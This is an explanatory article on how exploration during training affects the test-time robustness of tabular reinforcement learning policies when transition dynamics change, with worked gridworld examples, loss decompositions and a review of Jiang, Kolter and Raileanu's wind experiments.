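# Robustness of reinforcement learning policies to changed transition dynamics at test time

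## Transition dynamics, exploration methods and the test after training

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Its policy, the rule by which it picks actions, is robust to changed transition dynamics if it still earns high reward when actions have different effects than they had in training. Suppose an agent has learned the shortest route across a grid of cells in still air. The experimenter then turns learning off and adds a wind that occasionally pushes the agent off its route. The agent has plenty of experience in the cells along that route, but a gust can also drop it in a cell that it entered only twice in training, or never, and its choice of move there may be little better than a guess. How much it has learned about such a cell depends on how it explored during training. In *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization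 in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023) hypothesize that exploration during training plays a key role in how well an agent copes with new environments.

### One cell and its four moves

The usual model of such a problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states (here the cells of the grid), a set of actions (up, down, left and right), a reward after each move, a rule for where the agent starts, and the transition dynamics P(s'|s,a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s'. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current cell and the chosen move.

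In this example, the agent is in cell (2,2), where the first number is the column and the second is the row, counted downwards. In still air, every move succeeds. When there is wind, it carries the agent one cell further down after its move with probability 0.3.

| Move from (2,2) | Next cell in still air | Next cell in wind |
|---|---|---|
| up | (2,1) | (2,1) with probability 0.7; (2,2) with 0.3 |
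| down | (2,3) | (2,3) with probability 0.7; (2,4) with 0.3 |
| left | (1,2) | (1,2) with probability 0.7; (1,3) with 0.3 |
| right | (3,2) | (3,2) with probability 0.7; (3,3) with 0.3 |

The cells, moves and rewards are the same in both worlds. Only the probabilities differ.

The agent tries to get a high return, which is the discounted sum of its rewards over an episode. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. In one grid, Jiang and colleagues use γ = 0.9 and give a reward of 2 for reaching the goal and −0.04 for any other step. An agent three moves from the goal can then get a return of −0.04 − 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.81 × 2, or about 1.54. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return.

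### Q-learning

Q-learning works with a table that has one entry Q(s,a) for each pair of state and action. The entry estimates the return from taking a in s and acting as well as possible from then on. The correct entries, Q*, satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) max Q*(s',a')

where the sum runs over next states s' and the maximum over the next actions a'. Since P stands in the equation, every set of dynamics has its own Q*. Wind changes the correct table even when no reward has changed.

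The agent does not know P, and Q-learning has no need of it. After a move a from s that brings reward r and ends in s', the agent updates one entry with step size α:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s',a') − Q(s,a) ]

If the entry for moving right from (2,2) is 1.00, the reward for the move is −0.04, and the best entry in (3,2) is 1.50, then the target is −0.04 + 0.9 × 1.50 = 1.31, and with α = 0.1 the entry rises to 1.031. If the agent then explores and makes a bad move from (3,2), this update is unaffected, because its target used the best entry in (3,2) and not the move the agent made next. (Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, does use the next move, which matters in the cliff-walking experiments.) It also doesn't matter why the agent moved right, since the move has the same effects whether the agent chose it for its high value or at random. The agent can therefore explore and still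 learn the values of the greedy policy, the one that always takes the highest-rated action. This is called off-policy learning, and *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024) gives it as part of the reason why value-based methods need so much less data than methods that adjust a policy directly.

### Where each exploration rule takes the agent

Under ε-greedy exploration, the agent takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise the action with the highest estimated value. With four moves and ε = 0.1, it takes the highest-valued action 92.5% of the time, because the random choice sometimes picks that action too. Once the values near the start have settled, the agent's visits form a band around the current best route. Getting far from that route takes several non-greedy moves in a row, and the chance of three particular ones is (0.1/4)³, or one in 64,000. A larger ε widens the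 band, but exploration still doesn't favor cells the agent has rarely visited.

UCB, for upper confidence bound, does keep count. The rule comes from the multi-armed bandit, a problem with several slot machines and no states to move between. In its grid version the agent takes

argmax Q(s,a) + c √( log t / N(s,a) )

where t is the number of steps so far, N(s,a) the number of times that the agent has tried a in s, and c a constant that sets the weight of the bonus. After 10,000 steps and with c = 1, an action with a single try gets a bonus of about 3.0 and one with a hundred tries about 0.3. Jiang and colleagues note that this simple extension lacks the guarantees of the bandit original and behaves more like a count-based bonus. In their grids it is a very strong one. They tried values of c from 5 to 50 where no return can exceed 2. A 5×5 grid has about 100 pairs of cell and move, so 10,000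 evenly spread steps make 100 tries each, and even at c = 5 the bonus is then still 1.5. An agent in that position chooses largely by count. It should be said that the bonus enters only the choice of move and never the Q-learning update, so the agent does not set course for an unexplored corner at the far end of the grid. It evens out its moves within each cell it happens to enter, and on a small grid that is enough to spread it widely.

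Policy gradient methods do without the max. In the tabular version the agent stores a number θ(s,a) for each action in each state, turns these numbers into probabilities with the softmax function, π(a|s) = exp θ(s,a) / Σ exp θ(s,a'), and after an episode makes the actions that preceded high returns more likely. An entropy bonus keeps the probabilities from collapsing onto a single action too early:

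θ ← θ + α ( ∇J + β ∇H )

J is the expected return, ∇ the gradient with respect to θ, and β the weight of the bonus. H is the expected sum of the policy's entropy, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), over the states the agent passes through. (Jiang and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign, which would make a positive β reward low entropy.) A policy that chooses equally among four moves has an entropy of log 4, about 1.39; one that takes one move 97% of the time and each of the others 1% has an entropy of about 0.17. The bonus makes the agent vary its moves in the cells it already visits, but doesn't reward it for reaching new ones. How far this variation takes the agent depends on the layout.

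Policy gradients also differ from Q-learning in how they learn from reward. They update each move using the full return that follows it until the end of the episode, so one lucky trip to the goal changes the preferences in every cell along the way. One-step Q-learning carries the goal's value back one cell at a time, over repeated visits. Jiang and colleagues suspect that this accounts for part of the difference they find between policy gradients and ε-greedy Q-learning. Comparing the two families is therefore a weaker test of exploration than comparing ε-greedy with UCB.

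### The test with a frozen policy

The experimenter trains the agent under the training dynamics for a fixed budget, say 1,000 episodes, then freezes the policy and runs it under the test dynamics. The measure is the policy's average return, or a shortfall computed from it. Because both the training and the wind involve chance, the experimenter must repeat the whole procedure many times. Jiang and colleagues use 100 repetitions for each setting.

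Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this arrangement zero-shot policy transfer and define it to exclude any further training in the test environment and any data from it. They exclude these because current agents often learn too slowly or too dangerously to train where they will be used, and because anyone who has verified or audited a policy would have to do so again after each update. *Explore-Go* (2024), which also concerns exploration and generalisation, likewise excludes fine-tuning and any adaptation period.

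The definition in Kirk and colleagues allows a policy to use the whole history of the episode. Such a policy could detect the wind after a few gusts and change its behaviour while its parameters stay frozen. The tabular agents above have no such memory, so they respond to the cell a gust has put them in but cannot adjust to the wind itself.

Many things besides wind can change between training and test. In Kirk and colleagues' example of a self-driving car, a new location changes the start state, the weather and light change the observations, the road surface changes the transition dynamics, and a new destination changes the reward. Jeen separates reward from dynamics using a thermostat trained to hold a building at 22°C. Requiring it to hold 18°C instead changes the reward, while requiring it to hold 22°C in another building changes the dynamics. Recent work often calls all of these changes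 "context". *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) applies the term to dynamics and reward, and observes that deep reinforcement learning policies tend to overfit to their training context. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) instead holds the reward fixed and varies only physical properties such as gravity and friction.

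These changes affect a Q-learner in different ways. In one experiment, Jiang and colleagues train an agent from one corner of a 5×5 grid and test it from another. P and the rewards stay the same, so Q* does too, and a Q-learner with a perfect table would also be optimal from the new corner. A change in the observations also leaves the values of the underlying cells unchanged, but the agent may look up the wrong row. A change in the rewards or dynamics alters Q*, so a table that was perfect in training can be wrong at test even in the cells the agent visited most. Results about new start states therefore do not carry over directly to wind, though both changes put the agent in cells it rarely visited in training.

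The experimenter must also decide how the frozen policy chooses actions. In greedy evaluation it takes the highest-rated action in every state, and Jiang and colleagues test all their agents this way, by highest Q-value or highest probability. The alternative is to keep sampling actions with the randomness used in training. The choice makes an enormous difference for an agent trained with ε = 0.9, which would take its highest-rated action only 32.5% of the time if it sampled. Greedy evaluation removes that handicap, but it also removes any direct help from randomness. If the highest-rated action in a rarely visited cell runs into a wall and there is no wind, a deterministic policy repeats that action until time runs out. Over 250 steps at −0.04 each, the total penalty is 10, five times the reward for reaching the goal. A sampling policy would eventually leave the cell.

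### The limit that ε-greedy and UCB share

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the table converges to the optimal values with probability 1, provided that the agent goes on trying every action in every state and that the table has a separate entry for each pair. Regehr and Ayoub (2021), in *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely*, state the condition on the step sizes precisely. For every pair (s,a), summing only over the steps t at which the agent took a in s,

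Σ α_t = ∞ and Σ α_t² < ∞

The first sum guarantees that the updates can outweigh any initial error. The second makes them shrink fast enough for chance variation in the outcomes to average out. The theorem places no condition on the reason for a visit.

Both exploration rules can meet the condition on visits. With any ε above zero, an ε-greedy agent has some chance in each episode of reaching each reachable cell and trying each move there. Under UCB, log t grows without limit while the count of a neglected action stays the same, so the action's bonus eventually exceeds any difference in value. Given suitable step sizes and enough time, ε-greedy and UCB Q-learning therefore converge to the same table, Q* for the training dynamics. If one of them does better in the wind after 1,000 episodes, the cause is something the other needed more episodes to learn. The theorem does not extend to the policy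 gradient agent, which with a fixed β above zero maximises return plus entropy rather than return alone. Neither rule helps with cells that the agent can reach only when the wind pushes it there, because it cannot visit them while training in still air.

How slowly the table converges depends on the most neglected pair. Jiang and colleagues rely on a bound by Li and colleagues for the number of steps after which every entry is within δ of its correct value. Up to logarithmic factors it is

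1 / ( μ_min (1−γ)⁵ δ² ) + t_mix / ( μ_min (1−γ) )

where μ_min is the long-run share of steps that the agent spends on its least-visited pair, and t_mix measures how soon its whereabouts cease to depend on where it began. Halve μ_min and the bound doubles. *Gaussian Approximation for Asynchronous Q-learning* (2026) uses the same quantity to measure how actively a policy explores. On the 5×5 grid μ_min can be at most about 1/100, and an ε-greedy agent with a settled route may fall far below that. The bound presupposes a fixed exploring policy, whereas ε-greedy and UCB both shift as the table fills, so it makes the advantage of UCB plausible without proving it. Jiang and colleagues add that each new episode puts the agent back at the start, where visits pile up. The entries there become accurate long before those in the far corners, which is how an agent can have a perfect training return and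 a poor table.

Step sizes can make the neglect worse. These grid experiments use a step size of 0.05/√t, where t counts time steps across the whole table rather than visits to each cell. The squares of these step sizes sum to infinity, which violates the condition in Regehr and Ayoub. This does little harm in the limit when the training moves are deterministic, because there is no noise to average out. The shared count matters more in a finite run. By step 10,000 the step size is 0.0005, so a first visit to a neglected cell closes only 1/2000 of the gap to the target. *Risk-Averse Approximate Dynamic Programming with Quantile-Based Risk Measures* (2015) gives the extreme case for a shared count, in which the agent visits a state only at iterations 1, 2, 4, 8, ... and the step sizes at those visits may never add up to enough for convergence.

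Jiang and colleagues assume that a single policy is optimal in every environment of the family they consider. Wind can break that assumption, so even a value table that is perfect for still air may be wrong in wind. If the goal is two cells to the right of the agent and one cell down, the three shortest routes are equally good in still air, and a fully converged agent chooses among them at random, however it explored. In a downward wind it is better to go right first, because a gust can then carry the agent down to the goal's row. If the agent has already moved down, the gust carries it past that row.

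## How the loss under changed dynamics is measured

Wind can lower the agent's return because the agent never learned a good move in the cell a gust pushes it into, or because the best route in still air is a poor one in wind. More exploration in still air can fix only the first problem. Testing whether exploration helps therefore requires separating the two losses, but most of the usual measures combine them.

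### Suboptimality and its reference

Suboptimality is the return of a reference policy minus the return of the learned policy under the same dynamics. The number is hard to interpret unless the experimenter specifies the reference policy. Let J_test(π) be the expected return of policy π under the test dynamics, π̂ the learned policy, π*_test the best policy for the test dynamics, and π*_train the best policy for the training dynamics.

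Chen and Hu (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, study policies that train in simulators with varied physical parameters and then run in the real world. They define the "sim-to-real gap" as the value of π*_test, an optimal policy for the real world, minus the value of the learned policy. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) uses the same definition. Measured this way, the loss is never negative, and it is zero only if no policy does better than the learned one in the test world.

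If π*_train is the reference, the loss is the return the agent misses because it learned its training environment imperfectly. An agent with a perfect table therefore has zero loss, no matter how badly its route suits the wind.

The reference can also be a hand-written rule. In the wind test of Jiang and colleagues, for example, the oracle always moves towards the goal. If the rule is not optimal, the measured loss is too small by the difference between optimal performance and the rule's performance, and an agent that outperforms the rule has a negative loss.

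On a small grid, the experimenter knows P, though the agent doesn't, and can compute both optimal policies by value iteration. This starts with a table of zeros, replaces each entry with the right-hand side of the Bellman optimality equation, and repeats until the values stop changing. Using the training P gives π*_train, and using the test P gives π*_test. To find a policy's test return, the experimenter repeats the procedure under the test P with the policy's own action in place of the maximum.

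### Shift loss and coverage loss

Putting π*_train between the other two policies splits the loss:

J_test(π*_test) − J_test(π̂) = [ J_test(π*_test) − J_test(π*_train) ] + [ J_test(π*_train) − J_test(π̂) ]

The middle term cancels, so the equation holds exactly for any learned policy and any pair of dynamics. We call the first bracket the shift loss, which is the test return lost because the best policy for the training dynamics is not the best for the test dynamics. We call the second the coverage loss, which is the test return lost because the agent never learned what to do in states that training rarely reached.

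Here, the "best" policy for training, π*_train, must take the best action under the training dynamics in every cell, including cells that no agent could have reached in training. A policy that follows the shortest route is optimal from the start cell in training even if it would walk into a wall somewhere off the route, because it never gets there in training, but wind may take it there.

Two routes to a goal illustrate the split. The step into the goal gives a reward of 2, and every other step gives −0.04. Route A takes two steps, for an undiscounted return of 1.96, and route B takes four, for 1.88. In training every step succeeds, so π*_train takes A. At test time the first step of A fails with probability 0.4, while every step of B still succeeds.

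Suppose first that a slip puts the agent in a side cell two steps from the goal. An agent that has learned the way from there gets 1.92 after a slip and averages 0.6 × 1.96 + 0.4 × 1.92 = 1.944. Route A is still better, so the shift loss is zero. Another agent also takes A but never learned how to reach the goal from the side cell. It loops there until the episode times out with a total of −10, and averages 0.6 × 1.96 + 0.4 × (−10) = −2.824. The difference of 4.768 is all coverage loss, which better exploration could have prevented if the side cell is reachable in training.

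Now suppose a slip ends the episode with a total of −1, as if the agent had fallen into a hole. Route A then averages 0.6 × 1.96 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.776, while B still earns 1.88. An agent with a perfect table for the training dynamics takes A and loses 1.104, all of it shift loss. No amount of exploration in the training world would have changed this choice. If the experimenter compared the agent with an oracle that always takes A, both would earn 0.776 and the reported loss would be zero, even though the agent earns less than half of what it could.

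What happens after A slips matters more here than how often it slips. If a slip leads to the side cell, A averages 1.96 − 0.04p at slip probability p, which beats B even if every first step slips. If a slip leads to the hole, A averages 1.96 − 2.96p, and B is the better route once p exceeds 0.027.

| A slip on route A | Agent | Training return | Test return | Shift loss | Coverage loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
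| leads to the side cell | takes A, knows the side cell | 1.96 | 1.944 | 0 | 0 |
| leads to the side cell | takes A, loops in the side cell | 1.96 | −2.824 | 0 | 4.768 |
| ends the episode at −1 | takes A, perfect table | 1.96 | 0.776 | 1.104 | 0 |
| ends the episode at −1 | takes B, stopped training early | 1.88 | 1.88 | 1.104 | −1.104 |

The agent in the last row has a negative coverage loss because it stopped training before it discovered that A was shorter, and so happens to avoid the hole. The second bracket also includes the effects of anything else that may make a learned policy differ from π*_train. For example, a policy gradient agent with a fixed entropy bonus isn't trained to find π*_train. If the bonus leads it to take a safer route, the gain appears as negative coverage loss, although it may have little to do with which cells the agent visited.

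Ties between policies that are optimal in training cause a different problem. If B also took two steps, both routes would be optimal in training, and at test B would earn 1.96 and A 0.776. The shift loss would be 1.184 if π*_train took A and zero if it took B, and any given agent's coverage loss would be 1.184 lower in the first case than in the second. Such ties are common in open grids. An experimenter can average over the tied policies or report the range, but has to state the rule used.

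Neither reference policy depends on how the agent explored. When an ε-greedy agent and a UCB agent face the same test dynamics, the reference cancels out, and their losses differ by the same amount as their test returns. The choice of reference can't change which agent has the lower loss, but it does change how much loss appears to remain, and it affects every comparison between different test dynamics.

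Two other papers split the loss in related ways. *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told* (2026) measures regret against an oracle optimized in the target dynamics and separates a training error from a policy adaptation error. *POLAR* (2025), which studies rules for choosing medical treatments step by step, has a "model shift error" and a "policy optimization error". Its model shift is the mismatch between estimated and true transition dynamics, so it shrinks as the data grow, but the shift loss in the hole example stays at 1.104 however long the agent trains. Both papers use their terms to bound the loss from above, whereas the equation here gives the loss exactly.

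### The fall from the training return

Outside small problems π*_test is usually unknown, and the easiest substitute is to compare a policy with itself. Kirk and colleagues define the train-test gap, which they call the generalisation gap, as

gap(π) = J_train(π) − J_test(π)

with each return averaged over a set of environments. With one training world and one test world, this is just the fall from the training return.

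A random policy can have a gap of zero, because it does equally badly in both worlds. The agent on route B in the table also has no gap. The gap includes any loss that no policy could have avoided. The agent with the perfect table earns 1.184 less when the hole appears, but its suboptimality is 1.104, because the best policy in the test world earns 0.08 less than the agent earned in training. If the test world is easier than the training world, the gap can be negative even for an agent that performs badly there.

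Kirk and colleagues add that the size of the gap may mean nothing when rewards aren't comparable between training and test. They still find the gap useful because someone deploying an agent in an unfamiliar setting may prefer the one whose performance stays closer to its training level, even if another agent has the higher test return. They advise reporting test performance first and using the gap to break ties, or when assurance about the result matters more than its expected level.

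A small gap between training and test scores can be misleading, because a method may do poorly on both. *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023) reports this for several methods that generate their own training levels. Pan (2026), in *TAPE*, trains agents on cellular automata, rows of cells that update by a fixed rule, and tests them on rules they have not met. The success rate of Rainbow, a deep Q-learning method, falls by 0.090, from 0.147 to 0.057, the smallest fall among 14 methods. A planner called SGN-MPC falls by 0.593, but its test success rate of 0.203 is still more than three times Rainbow's. It is uncertain which method does better at test, because the test covers only five held-out tasks and the 95% intervals overlap (0 to 0.130 for Rainbow and 0.007 to 0.399 for SGN-MPC).

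The loss is also more complicated to measure when the agent keeps learning after the change. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) report the immediate impact of a shift separately from an adaptation score that includes recovery time. Only the immediate impact applies to a frozen policy. Their rankings of methods also depend on which part of the environment changes.

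Some researchers divide the fall by the original performance. Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025), in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, define the excess risk under noise as J_noisy − J_clean and its rate as

(J_noisy − J_clean) / J_clean

J is a cost here, so a positive result means that noise makes the policy worse. The noise affects the agent's observations, not the transition dynamics, but the formula would also work for a change in dynamics such as wind. The division makes sense because costs in this setting cannot be negative. Percentage losses become misleading when applied to returns, which can be negative or close to zero. The looping agent in the table loses 244% of its training return, and for an agent with a training return near zero, even a small fall would be a very large percentage.

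### Normalized scores

Returns from different tasks come in different units, so benchmarks rescale them:

score = (J − J_low) / (J_high − J_low)

J_low is usually the return of a random policy. The choice of J_high varies, and the meaning of a perfect score varies with it.

*Cross-Domain Offline Policy Adaptation via Selective Transition Correction* (2026) multiplies the score by 100 and uses an expert's return in the changed environment as J_high. For halfcheetah, a simulated running robot, that return is 7,357 when the friction changes and 12,135 when the body changes, while J_low is −280 in both cases. A policy that earns 7,000 therefore scores 95 under the friction change and 59 under the body change. This scoring is reasonable if each expert is about as good as possible in its own environment. But for the one-legged hopper, the listed expert return is 3,234.30 under changes of gravity,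 body and friction alike. The best attainable return is unlikely to be the same to two decimals under all three changes, so a score of 100 for the hopper probably doesn't mean optimal performance.

*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) sets J_high to the return of an ordinary trained policy, so a score of 1 means "as good as standard training" and a better method can score above 1. An experimenter can also keep J_low and J_high fixed for each task across all shifts. Equal returns on a task then always get equal scores, but a score of 1 may be impossible to reach under a harsh shift.

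### One number for many possible worlds

So far the test world has been a single one. If the wind could have any strength within some range, the experimenter may care about the worst result in that range:

J_worst(π) = min J_P(π), over all dynamics P in the set

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library and benchmark of robust learning methods, describes the classical aim of such methods as maximizing the worst-case return. With a hole beside route A and a slip probability anywhere from 0 to 0.4, the worst-case return is 0.776 for route A and 1.88 for route B. A benchmark tests only a finite list of settings, so the minimum return it finds can only be equal to or higher than the minimum over all the dynamics that might occur.

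This measure can't distinguish between policies if the set includes dynamics that make the goal unreachable, because every policy then has a worst case of −10. The worst suboptimality over the set would still distinguish between them, because all policies do equally well when the goal is unreachable and so have zero suboptimality there. The worst suboptimality is 1.104 for A (at p = 0.4) and 0.08 for B (at p = 0).

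Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, take an average instead. Their agents train in simulators with randomly drawn physical parameters. A policy's "optimality gap" is the highest average return that any single policy can reach over these simulators, minus the policy's own average return. This is a more lenient reference than a separate optimum for each world. If the slip probability is 0 or 0.4 with equal chance, always taking B is the best single policy, at 1.88, so its gap is zero. Choosing the better of A and B for each world would average 1.92.

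Muratore and colleagues also show that an optimum estimated from samples is too high on average. The optimizer picks the policy that does best on the sample, and part of that policy's lead is luck. For example, if two policies are both worth exactly 1, and each one's sampled average is independently equally likely to be 0.9 or 1.1, the higher of the two averages is 1.05 in expectation. Suboptimality measured against the estimated optimum is therefore also too large on average, though the bias shrinks as the sample grows.

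### Discounting and step limits

Jiang and colleagues train with a discount factor of 0.9 but report undiscounted returns. This is common and can make a considerable difference. Without discounting, looping for 250 steps lowers the return by 10. With γ = 0.9, it lowers the return by only 0.4 because the later penalties hardly count. The looping agent's coverage loss then drops from 4.768 to 0.78.

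The mismatch can also create a loss when the dynamics don't change. Suppose the slip into the hole has probability 0.1, and an agent learns the optimal policy in that same world with γ = 0.9. Its discounted return is 1.48 for A and 1.35 for B, so it takes A. The undiscounted returns are 1.664 for A and 1.88 for B, so the experimenter would record a suboptimality of 0.216 even though the agent is optimal for the objective it was trained on. The references have to use the agent's discount factor for the shift loss to reflect only the shift.

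The step limit matters just as much for agents that get stuck. Jiang and colleagues chose 250 steps, ten times the number of cells in their 5×5 grid, to speed up the simulation. The same looping agent's loss would be 1.568 at a limit of 50 and 16.768 at a limit of 1,000. The limit can also change how agents rank. An agent that always wanders for 100 steps before it enters the goal gets a return of −2.00. This is better than the looping agent's return at a limit of 250 (−2.824) but worse than its return at a limit of 150 (−1.224). The share of episodes that reach the goal avoids this problem, since it is 60% for the looping agent at any of these limits.

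### Averages over runs

The looping agent's mean return of −2.824 averages episodes that return 1.96 and episodes that return −10, so an estimate from 100 test episodes would have a standard error of about 0.59. On a small grid, the experimenter can avoid this noise by computing the test return exactly, though the results will still vary between training runs.

Suppose 90 of 100 agents learn the side cell and ten do not. The mean test return is 1.467, which no agent gets, and the standard deviation is 1.43. A band of one standard deviation around the mean would reach 2.9, although no return can exceed 1.96. A plot of means and bands does not show that most agents do fine and a few fail badly.

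Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, examined how far such summaries can be trusted. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then drew smaller sets of runs from the results to see what a researcher with fewer runs would have reported. The median score over games, which was the usual summary at the time, varied so much that estimating it precisely took about 50 to 100 runs. An algorithm can also score zero on nearly half the games without changing its median.

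They recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarter of all runs and averages the rest. It needs far fewer runs than the median to detect the same improvement. For the hundred agents on route A, though, it equals 1.944 and leaves out all ten failures. That is a serious drawback in a study of robustness, where rare disasters may be what matters most. Their other main summary does count the failures. It is also called the optimality gap, but is unrelated to that of Muratore and colleagues. It is the average amount by which runs fall short of a target score, with no credit for exceeding it. With a target of 1.944, it comes to 0.477 here. On a longer version of the Atari benchmark, algorithms ranked differently under the two measures, because newer algorithms did better on average but worse on the games where they were below human level.

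Agarwal and colleagues also propose plotting, for each score, the fraction of runs that exceed it. For the hundred agents, the curve would stay at 0.9 from just above −2.824 up to 1.944, making the split obvious. They estimate uncertainty with a stratified bootstrap, in which they draw runs with replacement within each task, recompute the summary, repeat this many times, and report the range containing the middle 95% of the results.

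They also found that some authors had reported the best score reached at any time during training while others had reported the final one, and that this difference in protocol affected the scores more than the actual difference between the algorithms did. An experimenter makes a similar mistake in the wind test by saving the policy at several points in training and keeping the one that does best in the wind. This uses data from the test dynamics, so the result is no longer zero-shot.

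## Three exploration methods on a 7×7 grid with wind added at test time

Before they added wind, Jiang and colleagues ran a simpler experiment on a 5×5 grid in which only the start cell changes between training and test. The agent starts in the top left corner, (0,0), in training and in the bottom left corner, (0,4), at test. The goal is always in the top right corner, (4,0). Moves are deterministic, and a move against the edge leaves the agent where it is. The rewards are again 2 for entering the goal, which ends the episode, and −0.04 for every other step. The shortest route takes four moves in training, for an undiscounted return of 1.88, and eight at test, for 1.72.

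Each agent trained for 1,000 episodes of at most 250 steps. Jiang and colleagues tried ten settings of each exploration method, repeated each setting 100 times, and used greedy evaluation. All three methods soon found the shortest route from the training start, but their results from the new start were very different.

| Method | Settings tried | Best setting | Result from the new start |
|---|---|---|---|
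| Q-learning with UCB | c from 5 to 50 | 45 | finds the shortest route, with almost no variation between runs |
| Policy gradient with entropy bonus | β from 0 to 0.9 | 0.1 | in between |
| Q-learning with ε-greedy | ε from 0 to 0.9 | 0.9 | lowest return, most variation between runs |

The averages behind this ranking are easy to misread because they combine runs that reach the goal with runs that loop. On this grid, a greedy agent with no ties in its table either reaches the goal within 24 moves, with a return of at least 1.08, or loops until the time limit and gets −10. If every run that reaches the goal takes the shortest route, an average suboptimality of 1 means that about one run in twelve looped.

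### The wind test

The second experiment uses a 7×7 grid. The agent starts at (0,3), on the left edge, both in training and at test. The goal is at (4,2), four columns to the right and one row up. The agent again trains without wind, but at test a gust blows it two rows down with probability 0.4 on every step. The idea comes from the windy gridworld in Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook.

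The wind pushes the agent down 0.8 rows per step on average, and a move covers only one row, so an agent climbing against it gains 0.2 rows per move. Whether the agent moves right or up toward the goal, it ends the step one cell closer with probability 0.6 and one cell further away with probability 0.4. On an endless grid, reaching a goal five cells away would take 25 moves on average. The real grid takes fewer because the wind can't push the agent below row 6, the bottom edge.

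Jiang and colleagues do not specify whether their oracle goes right or up when both moves would bring it closer to the goal, and in the wind this makes a difference. Suppose that the gust follows the move, that the edge stops the agent, and that the agent has to end its step on the goal for the episode to finish. Solving the Bellman equation for this grid then gives the following averages, ignoring the step limit:

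| Policy in the wind, from (0,3) | Average number of moves | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| goes right until it is in the goal's column, then up | 14.4 | 1.47 |
| goes up to the goal's row first, then right | 20.1 | 1.24 |
| best possible | 14.4 | 1.47 |

Going up first is worse because gusts push the agent back down while it is still moving right. An agent that moves right first often ends up at the bottom edge, where further gusts have no effect, and then needs to climb only once. The reference is therefore either the test optimum or 0.23 below it, depending on how the oracle breaks ties.

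Heading for the goal isn't always the best choice in this wind. From (4,1), directly above the goal, moving down takes 4.0 moves on average because a gust may carry the agent past the goal to (4,4). Moving up and waiting for a gust to drop the agent onto the goal takes 2.5. This doesn't affect the reference, because an agent that always heads for the goal from (0,3) never gets above the goal's row.

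The same calculation shows that shift loss must be small. Without wind, five routes from start to goal are equally short. A policy that is optimal without wind and breaks ties by going right is also optimal with wind from this start, and the worst way of breaking ties loses only 0.23. Any loss much larger than that is coverage loss. The test therefore satisfies the assumption that a single policy is nearly optimal in every environment, and is well suited to finding out what an agent failed to learn.

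Much of what the agent needs to know concerns the bottom of the grid. With wind, an agent that goes right four times has landed in the bottom row in 52% of episodes by the time it reaches the goal's column, whereas its best routes in training never go below row 3. The bottom row is also the only place where the wind can't free a stuck agent. Elsewhere, a gust soon moves an agent that keeps walking into a wall, but in the bottom row the agent stays where it is until the episode times out. It also gets stuck until the timeout if the best-rated moves in two neighbouring cells of that row point at each other.

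### What the plots show

Jiang and colleagues report the wind results as curves, without a table of final values. They describe the results as similar to those on the 5×5 grid, but with lower optimal returns and more variance at test for all methods, since the wind is random. One set of plots shows the mean and standard deviation of each method's training and test suboptimality over 100 runs, on a scale from 0 to 7. The two versions of the oracle differ by only a few tenths, which is too little to read reliably on that scale.

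Another set of plots shows the mean test return for all ten settings of each method. The scale for ε-greedy extends down to −12, while those for UCB and policy gradient stop at −4. Some ε-greedy settings evidently did far worse, at least at some stage of training, than any setting of the other two methods. This fits the 5×5 experiment, where ε-greedy was very sensitive to its setting and the other two methods weren't. It is less clear how far the best ε-greedy setting falls behind in the wind, so the ranking of the methods is more reliable than the size of any gap between them.

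If the scale reflects the data, episodes on the 7×7 grid must have been allowed more than 250 steps, because with that limit no return can be lower than −10. Ten steps per cell, as on the 5×5 grid, would give a limit of 490. An episode in which the agent gets stuck immediately would then have a return of −19.6, and a few such episodes would lower the mean considerably.

### The explanation from rarely visited cells

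Jiang and colleagues attribute the ranking to how often the agents visit the cells that matter only at test. Their argument starts from a bound by Li and colleagues that depends on μ_min, the share of steps that go to the least-visited pair of cell and move. The smaller μ_min is, the more steps Q-learning needs. Li and colleagues also show that, with high probability, μ_min is at least two thirds of the lowest visit frequency observed so far. An exploration rule that raises the lowest count, as UCB does, therefore also raises this lower bound on μ_min.

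The bound covers the whole table, so it doesn't explain why an agent with a poor table does perfectly in training. The paper explains this with an idea from Kearns and Singh, which is to remove from the training problem every pair of cell and move that the agent visits less often than some threshold. If the best route from the start remains, solving this smaller problem is enough for a perfect training return. The agent also solves it sooner, because it visits even the rarest remaining pair reasonably often. The best training route uses four of the 96 pairs of non-goal cell and move on the 5×5 grid, and five of 192 on the 7×7 grid. The agent therefore needs very little of its table until the experimenter moves the start or turns on the wind.

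To account for the agent's frequent visits to cells around the start in their theory, Jiang and colleagues replace the episodic problem with a continuing one, in which the agent returns to the start after reaching the goal. They note that the two problems' optimal policies can differ, though they may be close for many common problems.

They compare the effect with a known problem in imitation learning, where a program learns by copying an expert. Small mistakes take the learner into situations the expert never demonstrated, where it makes larger mistakes. The DAgger method addresses this by collecting the expert's advice in the situations the learner gets into. Exploration does something similar without an expert, because an agent that has wandered off the route in training has had to find its way back.

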